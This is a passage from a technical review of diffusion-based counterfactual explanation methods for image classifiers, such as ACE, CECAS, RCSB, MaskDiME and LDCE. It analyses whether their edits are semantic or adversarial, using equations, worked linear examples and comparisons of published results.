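Noising and denoising an image before classification is also used as a defence called adversarial purification. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version called DiffPure, which adds a small amount of noise to a possibly attacked image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and classifies the result. DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier or knowing the type of attack.

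Their theory explains why the noise must be neither too weak nor too strong. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to level $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a measure of how different two distributions are, never increases along the way:

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)}{\partial t}\le 0$$

With enough noise, the attacked images therefore become hard to distinguish from clean ones. A second result limits how far the purified image $\hat x$ can end up from the clean image $x$. With high probability,

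$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\le\lVert\epsilon_a\rVert+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's perturbation, and $\gamma$ grows with the noise level. $C_\delta$ depends on the number of pixels and the required probability, and $C_s$ bounds the size of the diffusion model's estimated gradient of log-probability. Without noise, only $\lVert\epsilon_a\rVert$ remains, because purification leaves the attacked image unchanged. The other two terms grow with the noise, so this bound describes only the damage that noise does, and the argument for its benefit comes from the first result.

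That first result holds for any two sets of images, including smiling and unsmiling faces. For two single images that differ by $\delta$, the divergence after noising is

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

How well noise hides the change $\delta$ depends only on its size, not on whether a person could name it. Noise obscures small changes first, so it can hide a slight smile before it hides a strong meaningless pattern. The denoiser therefore has to separate the two, and it tends to produce whatever is likely in its training data.

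Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure protected better than adversarial training, by up to 7.68 percentage points on ImageNet. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) later found that DiffPure and similar defences are considerably weaker against attacks that account properly for the denoiser.

ACE also accounts for its denoiser, because its gradient passes through every denoising step, so the search favours any change that survives the filter and moves the classifier towards the target class. Survival alone is therefore not evidence that a change is semantic. Lee and Kim's attacks succeeded within a small limit on each pixel, so faint perturbations can survive denoising, at least for the small CIFAR-10 photographs in their main tests. ACE has no such limit and can make a visible change when that lowers the loss more easily, but nothing in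 the objective requires one.

The linear classifier $f=x_1+10x_2$ shows how an attack can pass through a filter. As before, the data form a thin cloud with a spread of 1 along $x_1$ and 0.1 along $x_2$, and the sign of $x_1$ is the correct class. Take noise of 0.34, about the strength of ACE's filter on CelebA, and an ideal denoiser that returns its average estimate. It shrinks $x_1$ to 90 per cent of its value and $x_2$ to 8 per cent. The filter and classifier together then compute about $0.90x_1+0.80x_2$. Starting from $(-2,0)$, the nearest point at which this score reaches zero is

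$$(-0.88,\ 0.99),\quad\text{which the filter turns into}\quad(-0.79,\ 0.08)$$

The filter increases the length of the shortest step from 0.2 to about 1.5, and $x_1$ moves a long way. But $x_1$ is still negative, so any slightly longer step in this direction gives an adversarial example. The filter also reduces $x_2$ from ten times its normal spread, which corresponds to an obvious artefact, to an ordinary value of 0.08. The attack is now realistic, but the new label is still incorrect.

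Stronger noise helps. With noise of 1, the nearest flip is about $(-0.08,\,0.38)$, so $x_1$ is almost zero. An image would lose much of its detail at that level, though, so ACE keeps the noise low.

### When the denoising schedule changes

If an edit works only with the filter used in the attack, a different filter should undo it. One of Jeanneret and colleagues' ablations comes close to this test. They passed the pre-explanations through the diffusion model again without a mask, once with the shortened schedule from the attack and once with all of the model's steps. These are the results for the smile task:

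| Version | FID | Split FID | Other face attributes changed, on average | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-explanation | 1.87 | 4.63 | 3.48 | 99.82 |
| Filtered with the shortened schedule | 8.31 | 10.30 | 3.43 | 99.97 |
| Filtered with all steps | 2.64 | 4.61 | 3.16 | 93.37 |
| Complete ACE, with mask and repainting | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.94 | 99.86 |

Running all the denoising steps lowers the flip rate from 99.97 to 93.37 per cent, and from 99.77 to 93.50 per cent on the age task. Jeanneret and colleagues say they expected this because the attack had optimised the images for the shortened schedule. That explanation is fair, and it implies that some of the edits are fitted to that schedule.

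The full schedule is also the better denoiser, since its FID is much lower. About one edit in fifteen therefore depends on something that the weaker denoiser leaves in and the better one removes. In the linear example, a denoiser that shrank $x_2$ twice as much would lower the score from zero to about $-0.4$ and undo the flip, but an edit that had moved $x_1$ well past zero would survive.

Alternatively, an edit may contain a real smile that is only just broad enough for the classifier, and the finer denoiser may weaken it slightly. The published totals don't distinguish the two cases, so someone would have to look at the edits that failed. If they still show a clear smile, something other than the smile had probably changed the classifier's answer.

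The 93.37 per cent also does not show that the remaining edits are semantic. Both schedules use the same trained network, so much of what passes through one will pass through the other. Lee and Kim found that attacks prepared with a shortened version of the denoising often still worked against the full defence. A stricter test would use a diffusion model with different weights, preferably trained on different images.

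The last row of the table is better evidence for ACE. The mask restores everything outside the strongly changed region, yet the flip rate stays at 99.86 per cent. The changes that flip the classifier's prediction are therefore nearly always in or near the visibly changed region, not spread over the background. But the repainting uses the shortened schedule again, and when Jeanneret and colleagues varied the schedule to get more diverse edits, they chose settings that preserved the flips.

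### When the classifier changes

Another test keeps the edited image and replaces the classifier. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of each classifier being explained to imitate its outputs, starting from different random weights. They counted how many successful edits also changed the copy's answer. An edit that works only because of the original classifier's particular weights should not change the copy's answer.

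| Task and classifier | ACE's flip rate (%) | Share of flips that carry over to the copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ResNet-18 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 51.0 | 80.4 |
| Smiling, with a misleading copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0 | 55.9 |
| Smiling, with a misleading copyright tag, vision transformer | 59.0 | 54.6 |
| Tissue samples (Camelyon17), ResNet-18 | 56.5 | 29.2 |

In the two tasks with a tag, a small mark in the corner of the photographs correlates with smiling. In the tissue task, benign and malignant samples come from different hospitals, so the classifier can use signs of the hospital instead of the disease. ACE does extremely well on the plain smile task, the source of most of its published evidence, but fewer than a third of its flips carry over on the tissue samples. Bender and colleagues also observe that some of ACE's successful edits are hard to distinguish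 from the originals, as an adversarial example would be.

The ACE results come from researchers who were testing a rival to their own method, and ACE's settings may not have suited the new tasks. A failure on the copy can also mean that the original classifier has a real peculiarity, which an explanation ought to reveal. Even so, the range from 98.0 to 29.2 per cent makes it risky to generalise from the results on smiles.

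In the same study, Bender and colleagues' own method also passes its gradients through a diffusion model. When they removed this filter in an experiment on artificial images of squares, the share of flips that carried over fell from 96.1 to 41.4 per cent, and the flip rate fell from 100 to 48.5 per cent. Filtering therefore makes adversarial edits much rarer in this setting, although ACE's results on tissue show that it is not always enough.

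### Penalising spurious features

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACE's filtered attack and adds a penalty. Its method, CECAS, addresses a different fault, in which edits change features that are only correlated with the target class. For example, when ACE made young women look old, some gained dark patches on the chin. Qiao and colleagues attribute these patches to the link between beards and age among the men in the data.

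CECAS takes the features that the explained classifier computes from an image and trains an autoencoder to split them into causal factors $C$, which determine the label, and spurious factors $S$. It then trains a small auxiliary classifier $g$ to predict the label from $S$ alone. The new objective is

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ L\bigl(f(F(x'));y'\bigr)+\alpha\,L_S\bigl(g(s),g(s')\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the explained classifier, $F$ is the diffusion filter, and $s$ and $s'$ are the spurious factors of the original and the edited image. $L_S$ is a soft cross-entropy that penalises any change in the auxiliary classifier's prediction. The attack can still flip the explained classifier, but it pays for doing so through features that $g$ recognises. CECAS also keeps ACE's repainting. It takes the mask from a separate attack with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is better at locating the pixels that need to change.

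Qiao and colleagues reran ACE for comparison:

| Task | Flip rate, ACE (%) | Flip rate, CECAS (%) | FID, ACE | FID, CECAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 99.05 | 99.65 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 77.50 | 97.85 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 63.45 | 96.15 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| CelebA-HQ, gender | 26.75 | 99.95 | 26.7 | 7.6 |
| Driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 99.90 | 99.50 | 9.5 | 15.3 |

The large lead on CelebA-HQ, the set of larger face images, is hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues list a 95.0 per cent flip rate for ACE on both its smile and age tasks, in line with ACE's original paper. Much of the lead may therefore come from a rerun in which ACE did unusually badly. On ordinary CelebA smiles the two methods are close, and on driving scenes ACE has the better FID.

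On ImageNet, CECAS flips the classifier's prediction in 93.33 per cent of edits from sorrel to zebra (76.67 for ACE), 100 per cent from cougar to cheetah (76.67 for ACE), and 83.33 per cent from Persian to Egyptian cat (80.00 for ACE). These percentages would fit samples of only 30 images per pair, so the last difference could be a single image. Qiao and colleagues also used the vision-language model GPT-4o to score the edits for validity, sparsity, closeness and realism. GPT-4o rated CECAS above the earlier methods on seven of eight tasks.

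The causal model behind the penalty assumes that $S$ and $C$ are independent and that $C$ alone determines the label. If both were strictly true, $S$ would carry no information about the label, so $g$ would have nothing to learn and the penalty would have no effect. In the beard example, the spurious feature correlates with age, so the two assumptions can't both hold. The penalty can work in practice only because an assumption fails or the autoencoder separates the factors imperfectly.

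A more serious problem for an explanation is that the classifier may actually use the features that CECAS holds fixed. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that changing such features is often neither meaningful nor actionable. That may be true for someone who wants to know how to get a different decision. But holding the features fixed would hide the evidence from an engineer who needs to know that the classifier treats dark chins as a sign of age.

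On the smile task, Qiao and colleagues find that the flip rate falls steadily as the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, increases. They infer that spurious shortcuts had produced many of the flips found with a weaker penalty. If so, those flips accurately reflected how the classifier behaves. Part of the fall may occur simply because almost any added constraint makes a flip harder to find.

CECAS may still fit its edits to the filter, because its attack follows gradients through the same kind of denoiser. Its penalty also relies on features computed by the explained classifier, and an adversarial pattern can alter these directly. A pattern that shifts the features in $C$ but not those in $S$ would incur no penalty, even if a person saw no change in the face. The reported measures cover flips, closeness and realism, but not whether an edit persists after passing through a different denoiser.

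The same question applies to FiRe, which also follows gradients through its generative network. Zeng and colleagues found that without early stopping, the flip rate on larger smiling faces stays at 99.9 per cent but the FID worsens from 1.98 to 3.47. Stopping early keeps the edit small but leaves the image closer to the decision boundary, where a slightly different denoiser could more easily reverse the classifier's prediction.

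## What is gained by confining the edit to a region?

ACE attacks the whole image and restores the less changed parts afterwards. Other methods hold part of the image fixed during the edit, mainly so that a viewer can tell what changed the classifier's prediction. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a jay that an earlier method edited until the classifier classified it as a bulbul. The edit altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these changes could have flipped the prediction, and the diffusion model may have made some of them for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A viewer who expects a bird classifier to rely on feathers will probably assume that the change to the feathers was responsible.

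Sobieski and colleagues then restricted the edit to the head and, separately, to the body. Both edits made the classifier predict "bulbul" and left the branch and the caption unchanged.

### Holding the rest of the image fixed

Most methods keep the rest of the image fixed the way ACE's repainting does. At each denoising step, they replace everything outside a mask with the original image, noised to match that step. No noise is left at the last step, so every pixel outside the mask returns to its original value. Unlike these methods, ACE repaints without guidance from the classifier. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, point out that the repainting could therefore undo the flip.

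The region can come from a user who paints it by hand, a segmentation model that outlines an object the user names, or an attribution map (heatmap). Some methods instead recompute the region at every denoising step.

An older approach needs no image generator. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) replaces regions of the image with regions from real photographs of the target class, and requires both regions to show the same part, such as a bird's head. Because the new pixels are copied from a photograph, gradient search cannot add a hidden pattern to them, but a copied head may not match the pose or lighting of the original image.

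### A bridge from a masked image

Sobieski and colleagues treat the edit as inpainting, or filling in a missing part of an image, and require the classifier being explained to assign the result to the target class. An ordinary diffusion model can inpaint, but its intermediate images are noisy everywhere, so they give the classifier little usable information. Their method, RCSB, starts from an image that is noisy only inside the region.

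It does this with a Schrödinger bridge, a random process that turns one given probability distribution into another while departing as little as possible from plain random diffusion. An ordinary diffusion model connects real images with pure noise, whereas a bridge can connect them with damaged images. Bridges are hard to compute in general. Sobieski and colleagues use a tractable kind by Liu and colleagues, which a network can learn from pairs of clean and damaged images. Between a clean image $x_0$ and its damaged version $x_1$, the intermediate images are

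$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1+\sqrt{\alpha\,t(1-t)}\;\epsilon$$

RCSB uses the deterministic version, with $\alpha=0$. Its damaged image $x_1$ contains noise $z$ inside the region and matches the original $x_0$ outside it, so outside the region $x_t$ equals the original at every $t$. Inside, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+tz$. The classifier therefore always receives an image with intact surroundings, and only the region is out of distribution.

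To keep some of the region's content, RCSB usually starts at $t=0.6$, where the region is 40 per cent original and 60 per cent noise. At each step it computes the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$ and takes the classifier's gradient through it. Adam, a standard optimiser, smooths the gradient over successive steps. RCSB divides the smoothed gradient $\bar g_n$ by $G$, the length of the first one, and updates the image:

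$$x_{n-1}=\mu_{n-1}\,\hat x_0+(1-\mu_{n-1})\Bigl(x_n+s\,\frac{\bar g_n}{G}\Bigr)$$

The weight $\mu_{n-1}$ rises to 1 at the last step, so the classifier's push fades out as the noise disappears. Sobieski and colleagues say they want this partly to avoid adversarial changes, which makes sense because a denoiser is worst at filtering out fragile directions when there is little noise. The published pseudocode adds the push to the whole image and never resets the pixels outside the region, so an implementation needs to add a reset to guarantee that those pixels stay the same.

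If the user doesn't provide a region, RCSB derives one from integrated gradients. This attribution method scores each pixel by multiplying its difference from a baseline image by the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image. The highest-scoring pixels are usually scattered, so RCSB divides the image into square cells, adds up the absolute scores in each, and selects the cells with the highest totals until they cover a chosen share of the image, such as 10 per cent.

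RCSB has an FID of 8.0 and a flip rate of 94.7 per cent on edits between zebras and sorrels for an ordinary ResNet-50. To find out what the bridge contributes, Sobieski and colleagues gave the same guidance and automatically chosen regions to three inpainting methods built on ordinary diffusion models. These flipped at least 96 per cent of the images, but their lowest FID was 42.5. So the guidance and the region are enough to change the classifier's prediction, and the bridge mostly makes the result more realistic. The bridge also keeps the computation moderate, at 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the generator, compared with 520 and 500 for ACE.

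### Pruning the attack's gradient

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also starts from an attribution map. Its method, ECED, uses ScoreCAM, which weights a network layer's activation maps by how much each affects the score of the original class. Pixels that score above 0.5 form the region. ECED then attacks the classifier through a latent diffusion model. It applies a reduced copy of the region's mask to the compressed code and sets the attack's gradient to zero outside the region.

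Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient $v$ is always less than 90 degrees from the full gradient $u$. Since $v$ is a part of $u$, the inner product $u\cdot v$ equals $\lVert v\rVert^2$, and the cosine of the angle is

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}=\sqrt q$$

where $q$ is the region's share of the squared gradient. As long as $q$ isn't zero, a small step along the pruned gradient still moves the classifier towards the target class. With $q=0.1$, the angle is 72 degrees and progress is slow. Luu and colleagues regard the slowness as useful, because the attack needs more rounds and so changes the region more.

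For a linear classifier, confining the shortest flip to the region multiplies the change to each pixel there by $1/q$. If a pattern over the whole image had to alter each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, a pattern confined to a region with $q=0.1$ would have to alter each pixel there by ten levels, which makes it easier to see, though it is still a pattern.

ECED has no robust helper, but it does prompt the diffusion model with the name of the target class, so some of the zebra's stripes may come from the prompt. Luu and colleagues did not test how much of the edit remains without the prompt.

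The background also changes slightly. A latent model's decoder rebuilds every pixel, so ECED runs 500 optimisation steps per image to adjust the decoder and the background's code until they closely reproduce the original background. The remaining mean squared error is 0.0081, a typical deviation of 4.5 per cent of the brightness range if pixel values run from −1 to 1, or 9 per cent if they run from 0 to 1. Luu and colleagues consider the background visually unaltered, but adversarial perturbations can be smaller than this. The deviation probably isn't adversarial, since the attack doesn't optimise the background. Pasting the original background back and running the classifier again would test this.

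ECED takes about 150 seconds per image, against 184 for ACE and 52 for DVCE in the same comparison.

### Masks that change during sampling

FastDiME, by Weng and colleagues, is the version of DiME that uses the one-step denoised estimate. It keeps DiME's rescaled gradient and finds the region to edit during the process. In the second half, when the estimate is no longer too blurred, it compares the estimate with the original at every step. It keeps changes only in the areas that differ most and resets both the noisy image and the estimate to the original elsewhere.

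For 1,000 smile edits, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes, ACE took 2 hours and 18 minutes, and FastDiME took 46 minutes, making it 16 times as fast as DiME. The 20-fold speedup that Weng and colleagues claim matches their version without a mask, which took 36 minutes. FastDiME also needs about an eighth of ACE's memory and changes fewer other face attributes than DiME (3.12 against 3.72 on average). A variant that runs twice, keeping the first run's mask fixed in the second, lowers the FID from 4.18 to 3.33, close to DiME's 3.17.

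A mask based on pixel differences covers whatever pixels have already changed, whether or not they matter to the classifier. MaskDiME, by Guo and colleagues, instead bases its mask on the gradient of the classification loss. At each step it averages the gradient's absolute value over the colour channels and lets the noisy image change only at the pixels with the highest values, which are the top 5 per cent for smiles and the top 10 per cent for most other tasks.

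A smaller mask, usually half that size, applies to the denoised estimate that goes to the classifier. Everything outside this mask comes from the original image. With a single mask, the estimate soon resembles the target class, so the classification gradient fades and the closeness terms dominate. Passing less of the edit to the classifier delays this fading. The masks can move from step to step, but each step resets everything outside the current mask to the original, so the finished image can differ from the original only within the last mask.

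Guo and colleagues tested the method's components on the smile task. COUT measures how quickly the classifier's prediction moves to the target class as edited pixels replace the original ones, in order of how much they changed. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher scores are better.

| Version | FID | COUT | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate, no mask | 95.76 | −0.16 | 55.2 |
| Guidance eight times as strong, no mask | 15.94 | 0.96 | 100.0 |
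| Fixed mask | 4.21 | 0.70 | 99.7 |
| One adaptive mask | 0.71 | 0.81 | 100.0 |
| Two adaptive masks | 0.71 | 0.87 | 100.0 |

Stronger guidance accounts for most of the improvement, including the whole rise in the flip rate. The adaptive mask then lowers the FID from 15.94 to 0.71 but worsens COUT somewhat, and the second mask recovers part of that loss. But FID falls when pixels are left unchanged, so any mask will lower it. MaskDiME's FID is 44 per cent below ACE's, while its split FID of 3.29 is only 17 per cent below. The FID of 95.76 in the first row is also puzzling. Guo and colleagues say that a pixel-difference mask behaves almost like no mask, yet FastDiME, which combines such a mask with a one-step estimate, has an FID of 4.18.

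MaskDiME is 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME and uses about a tenth of the memory of ACE or RCSB on faces. On ImageNet, the published results are as follows, with the FID before the flip rate in per cent:

| Method | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE ($\ell_2$) | 67.7 / 81.0 | 74.1 / 95.0 | 107.3 / 97.0 |
| DVCE | 33.1 / 57.8 | 46.9 / 99.0 | 46.6 / 98.5 |
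| FastDiME | 96.5 / 14.0 | 133.0 / 18.0 | 193.6 / 20.0 |
| ECED (ResNet-50) | 63.1 / 98.5 | 47.0 / 100.0 | 44.3 / 100.0 |
| RCSB | 8.0 / 94.7 | 17.2 / 100.0 | 23.0 / 100.0 |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 / 99.7 | 37.4 / 100.0 | 36.2 / 100.0 |

The FIDs come from different set-ups, so they are only roughly comparable. Sobieski and colleagues got DVCE's 33.1 for zebras and sorrels when they used the method to explain a ResNet-50. Luu and colleagues got 124.9 when they used DVCE to explain a Swin transformer. FastDiME's failure shows that a mask alone doesn't make an ordinary ImageNet classifier's gradients useful.

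### What a flip inside the region proves

Sobieski and colleagues claim that the constraint lets a viewer reason causally about the classifier. They are right in one respect: if only the region changed and the classifier's answer flipped, the region's new content was enough to flip it, given the rest of this image. An edit spread over the whole image doesn't support such a specific conclusion.

But a region's content can be sufficient to change the classifier's answer without being meaningful. The one-pixel attack confines the edit to the smallest possible region and still changes the answer. That pixel was sufficient, but nobody would conclude that the classifier recognises the object by it. A larger patch gives an attack far more pixels to change. Confining the edit therefore locates the decisive change, but we need other evidence to show that the change is semantic.

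A sufficient region need not be an important one either. Sobieski and colleagues paired images at random with brush-stroke masks that had nothing to do with their content:

| Area of the random mask | Zebra and sorrel: flip rate (%) | Cheetah and cougar (%) | Egyptian and Persian cat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 per cent | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| 20–30 per cent | 92.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

Sobieski and colleagues present these results as evidence of RCSB's versatility, but the results also show that almost any sizeable region works. The low FIDs, between 6.7 and 17.7, don't show whether the edits were meaningful. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that RCSB often left much of the random region unchanged, which would be equally consistent with a small patch of stripes or a faint adversarial attack.

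Regions chosen by three widely used attribution methods flipped the classifier's decision about as often as random masks did. Sobieski and colleagues tried 11 attribution methods on images of zebras and sorrels, with regions covering 20 per cent of the image. Occlusion, GradCAM and LIME had flip rates of 86.0, 87.1 and 88.4 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent for random masks covering 10 to 20 per cent. The plain gradient, which an attacker would also use to choose pixels, had the highest rate, at 98.4 per cent.

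A badly chosen mask can force the edit to be fragile. For our linear classifier $f=x_1+10x_2$, with all data on the line $x_2=0$, a mask that allows only the feature with the larger gradient to change selects $x_2$, so only the fragile edit is possible. MaskDiME chooses its pixels in this way, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can misplace its masks on ImageNet. Integrated gradients does better in this example. From a baseline of $(0,0)$, it gives the input $(-2,0)$ scores of $-2$ for $x_1$ and $0$ for $x_2$, so it selects $x_1$.

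The constraint is more convincing when the region contains a single thing that a person named in advance. Sobieski and colleagues had a segmentation model outline the animal, and RCSB still flipped the classifier's prediction for about 99 per cent of the images in each pair of classes. With regions painted by hand, they found that tiger colouring on either a cat's paws or its snout was enough to make the classifier predict "tiger", which shows that it needs neither of them in particular.

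Weng and colleagues go further by guiding the edit with a different classifier from the one being tested. To test whether a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays relies on pacemakers, which many heart patients have, they trained a second classifier to recognise pacemakers and used it to guide FastDiME in removing them. They then measured how the first classifier's confidence changed. They had trained three versions of the first classifier, with pacemakers in 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the enlarged-heart images. Removing the pacemakers shifted average confidence by 0.40, 0.14 and 0.01 respectively. Similar tests with chest drains, rulers beside skin lesions, and smiles in age prediction also gave the largest changes for the most biased classifiers.

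The edit did not use the suspected classifier's gradient, so the result can't be due to a pattern tailored to that classifier. Removing the pacemaker could still have altered signs of disease if the generator associates them with pacemakers. To limit this, Weng and colleagues trained the guiding classifier only on patients with the disease, and the mask keeps distant parts of the image unchanged. However, someone has to suspect the pacemaker before this test can be run.

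### What the mask can hide

A mask prevents distracting changes outside the chosen region, but it also rules out explanations that involve the rest of the image. For example, ACE's edits from zebra to sorrel sometimes changed the background as well as the animal, which suggested that the classifier uses context.

Cues spread over the whole image are harder still. Suppose a classifier responds to average brightness, and an increase of 2 per cent of the brightness range would flip its output. An edit confined to a tenth of the image has to brighten that part by 20 per cent of the range. The viewer sees a bright patch on, say, a bird's wing and concludes that the classifier relies on the wing. Brightening the wing was enough to flip the output, but that explanation is wrong. The same could happen with an overall colour cast or a fine texture. How well the methods detect such global cues is a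 separate empirical question.

Even a good attribution map can lead to an incomplete edit. In the version of the linear example where $x_2$ does predict the class, integrated gradients at the input $(-2,-0.1)$ gives $x_1$ a score of $-2$ and $x_2$ a score of $-1$, so a one-feature region again contains only $x_1$. Because the fixed $x_2$ still counts against the target class, the edit must move $x_1$ past 1 to flip the classifier's answer, although the correct class already changes at 0. The viewer sees an exaggerated change in $x_1$ but not the reason for it.

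A map for the original class can also miss a place where the target class needs something new. If a classifier recognises cowboys by their hats, the map may give no weight to the blank wall above a bareheaded man. Luu and colleagues see a related effect when they shrink the region by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which lowers the flip rate from 100 to 95 per cent on 100 images. So a failed edit doesn't prove that the region is irrelevant, since the region may be too small.

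Luu and colleagues applied ScoreCAM to several finished edits to check that the classifier uses the new details, and it highlighted the altered features. But they had also used ScoreCAM to choose where the edit could go, so if it systematically fails to highlight some kind of evidence, neither step will reveal it. Running the same edit without a mask is a more independent check. If the unmasked edit repeatedly changes something outside the region, the classifier may be using it, though the diffusion model may just be adding it.

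## What changes when the generator is a pretrained text-to-image model?

A mask limits where an edit can appear, but the diffusion model still generates the content. DiME and ACE use diffusion models trained on the same kind of images as the explained classifier, such as CelebA faces for a smile classifier. Someone who has a classifier but not its data, perhaps because the images are private, can't train such a model. A pretrained text-to-image model avoids this problem. Stable Diffusion, for example, is a latent diffusion model trained on a large collection of captioned images, and it can already generate faces, dogs, flowers and bridges.

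A pretrained text-to-image model has its own learned representation of each class. DVCE avoided this by using a diffusion model trained without class labels. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, has learned from captioned images what a zebra looks like, so it can generate one without any signal from the classifier being explained.

### Searching the compressed code

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* introduced two versions of a method called LDCE, both of which need the classifier's gradients. LDCE-txt uses Stable Diffusion with prompts such as "a photo of a zebra". LDCE-cls uses a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet with class labels, so only LDCE-txt works without a generator trained on the classifier's data. Schrodi and colleagues applied LDCE-txt to an ImageNet classifier and to classifiers of faces, pet breeds and flowers without training a generator for any of them.

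When Schrodi and colleagues followed the classifier's gradient in the autoencoder's compressed code, without a diffusion model, they got only imperceptible, adversarial changes, even though the code leaves out much of the fine detail that could carry an adversarial pattern. This is probably because an autoencoder learns to rebuild whatever image it receives, so its codes can describe an attacked photograph about as well as a clean one, and nothing in the search favours the more likely image. The changes became more meaningful when they ran a diffusion model on the code.

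LDCE then works much like DVCE, and also scales both gradients to unit length, but it noises and denoises the code instead of the image. At each step it computes the denoised estimate without the prompt and decodes it into an image for the classifier, so the gradient must pass back through both the decoder and the diffusion model.

### The consensus filter

The 2024 version of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports that this procedure alone gave blurry and unrealistic edits, so Schrodi and colleagues added a filter based on the diffusion model's implicit classifier. The explained classifier and the implicit classifier both estimate how to change the code to make the target class more probable. Where their estimates point in very different directions, LDCE discards the explained classifier's gradient.

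The filter works on one cell of the code's grid at a time. For cell $i$, let $v_i$ be the explained classifier's gradient and $w_i$ the corresponding part of $-[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$, the direction of the implicit classifier's gradient. The filtered gradient is

$$\tilde v_i=\begin{cases}v_i & \text{if the angle between } v_i \text{ and } w_i \text{ is at most } \gamma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

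On ImageNet, the threshold $\gamma$ is 45 degrees for LDCE-cls and 50 degrees for LDCE-txt. The filter never adds $w_i$ to the push, whereas DVCE's cone projection adds part of the robust classifier's gradient. A small step along $\tilde v$ still raises the explained classifier's target-class score, as does a small step along ECED's pruned gradient.

Some cells will pass by chance. Stable Diffusion's code has four numbers per cell, and two unrelated directions in four dimensions lie within an angle $\gamma$ (in radians) of each other with probability

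$$\frac{\gamma-\sin\gamma\cos\gamma}{\pi}$$

With a threshold of 50 degrees, about 12 per cent of cells would pass LDCE's filter even if the classifier's gradient were pure adversarial noise. LDCE then rescales what remains to unit length, which makes the surviving noise stronger. The diffusion model's denoising has to remove that noise.

The ImageNet results show a clear trade-off:

| Version | FID | Split FID | Flip rate (%) |
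|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE-cls without the filter | 21.7 | 27.1 | 98.4 |
| LDCE-cls with the filter | 14.0 | 19.3 | 83.1 |
| LDCE-txt without the filter | 38.0 | 44.2 | 98.5 |
| LDCE-txt with the filter | 21.0 | 26.5 | 84.4 |

The filter improves FID by changing what the edits contain, not by making them smaller. For LDCE-cls, the average $\ell_1$ distance from the original is 12,337 without the filter and 12,375 with it. Because the edits change, about 15 per cent of the images no longer flip. Some of the lost flips may have been adversarial, while others may have relied on features that the classifier uses but the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class.

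LDCE's lead over DVCE depends on the version of the paper. The 2023 preprint reports an FID of 23.9 and a flip rate of 84.0 per cent for DVCE on this test, but the 2024 version reports 15.1 and 99.6 per cent. On the later figures, LDCE-cls produces only slightly more realistic images than DVCE and flips far fewer of them. LDCE-txt has a worse FID than DVCE, though it needs neither a robust helper nor a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

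Schrodi and colleagues also compared LDCE with ACE on the three pairs of ImageNet classes from the ACE paper. The table gives the split FID, COUT and flip rate (%), in that order, from the 2024 version. A higher COUT is better.

| Pair of classes | ACE ($\ell_2$) | LDCE-cls | LDCE-txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 98.4 / −0.25 / 81 | 113.8 / −0.06 / 88 | 121.7 / −0.21 / 81 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 102.5 / 0.12 / 95 | 91.8 / 0.51 / 100 | 110.8 / 0.34 / 98 |
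| Egyptian and Persian cat | 160.4 / 0.34 / 97 | 140.0 / 0.52 / 99 | 161.5 / 0.56 / 99 |

"Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations" describes both versions of LDCE as consistently superior to ACE except on ordinary FID. The split FIDs don't support this, since LDCE-txt is worse than ACE on all three pairs and LDCE-cls is worse on zebras and sorrels. LDCE does have better COUT throughout, and its flip rates are at least as high. It is also faster, taking 156 seconds for four edits, while ACE takes 184 seconds for one on the same graphics card.

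LDCE-txt does surprisingly well on CelebA-HQ with a general diffusion model, whereas earlier methods use models trained on faces. Its smile FID is 13.3, between ACE's 3.2 and DiME's 18.1, and its flip rate is 93.0 per cent. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on the faces lowers the FID only to 12.1, so specialised training helps little on this task. But faces are common in captioned web images, and Schrodi and colleagues warn that general models may do worse in specialised fields such as biomedical imaging.

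### What the filter can suppress

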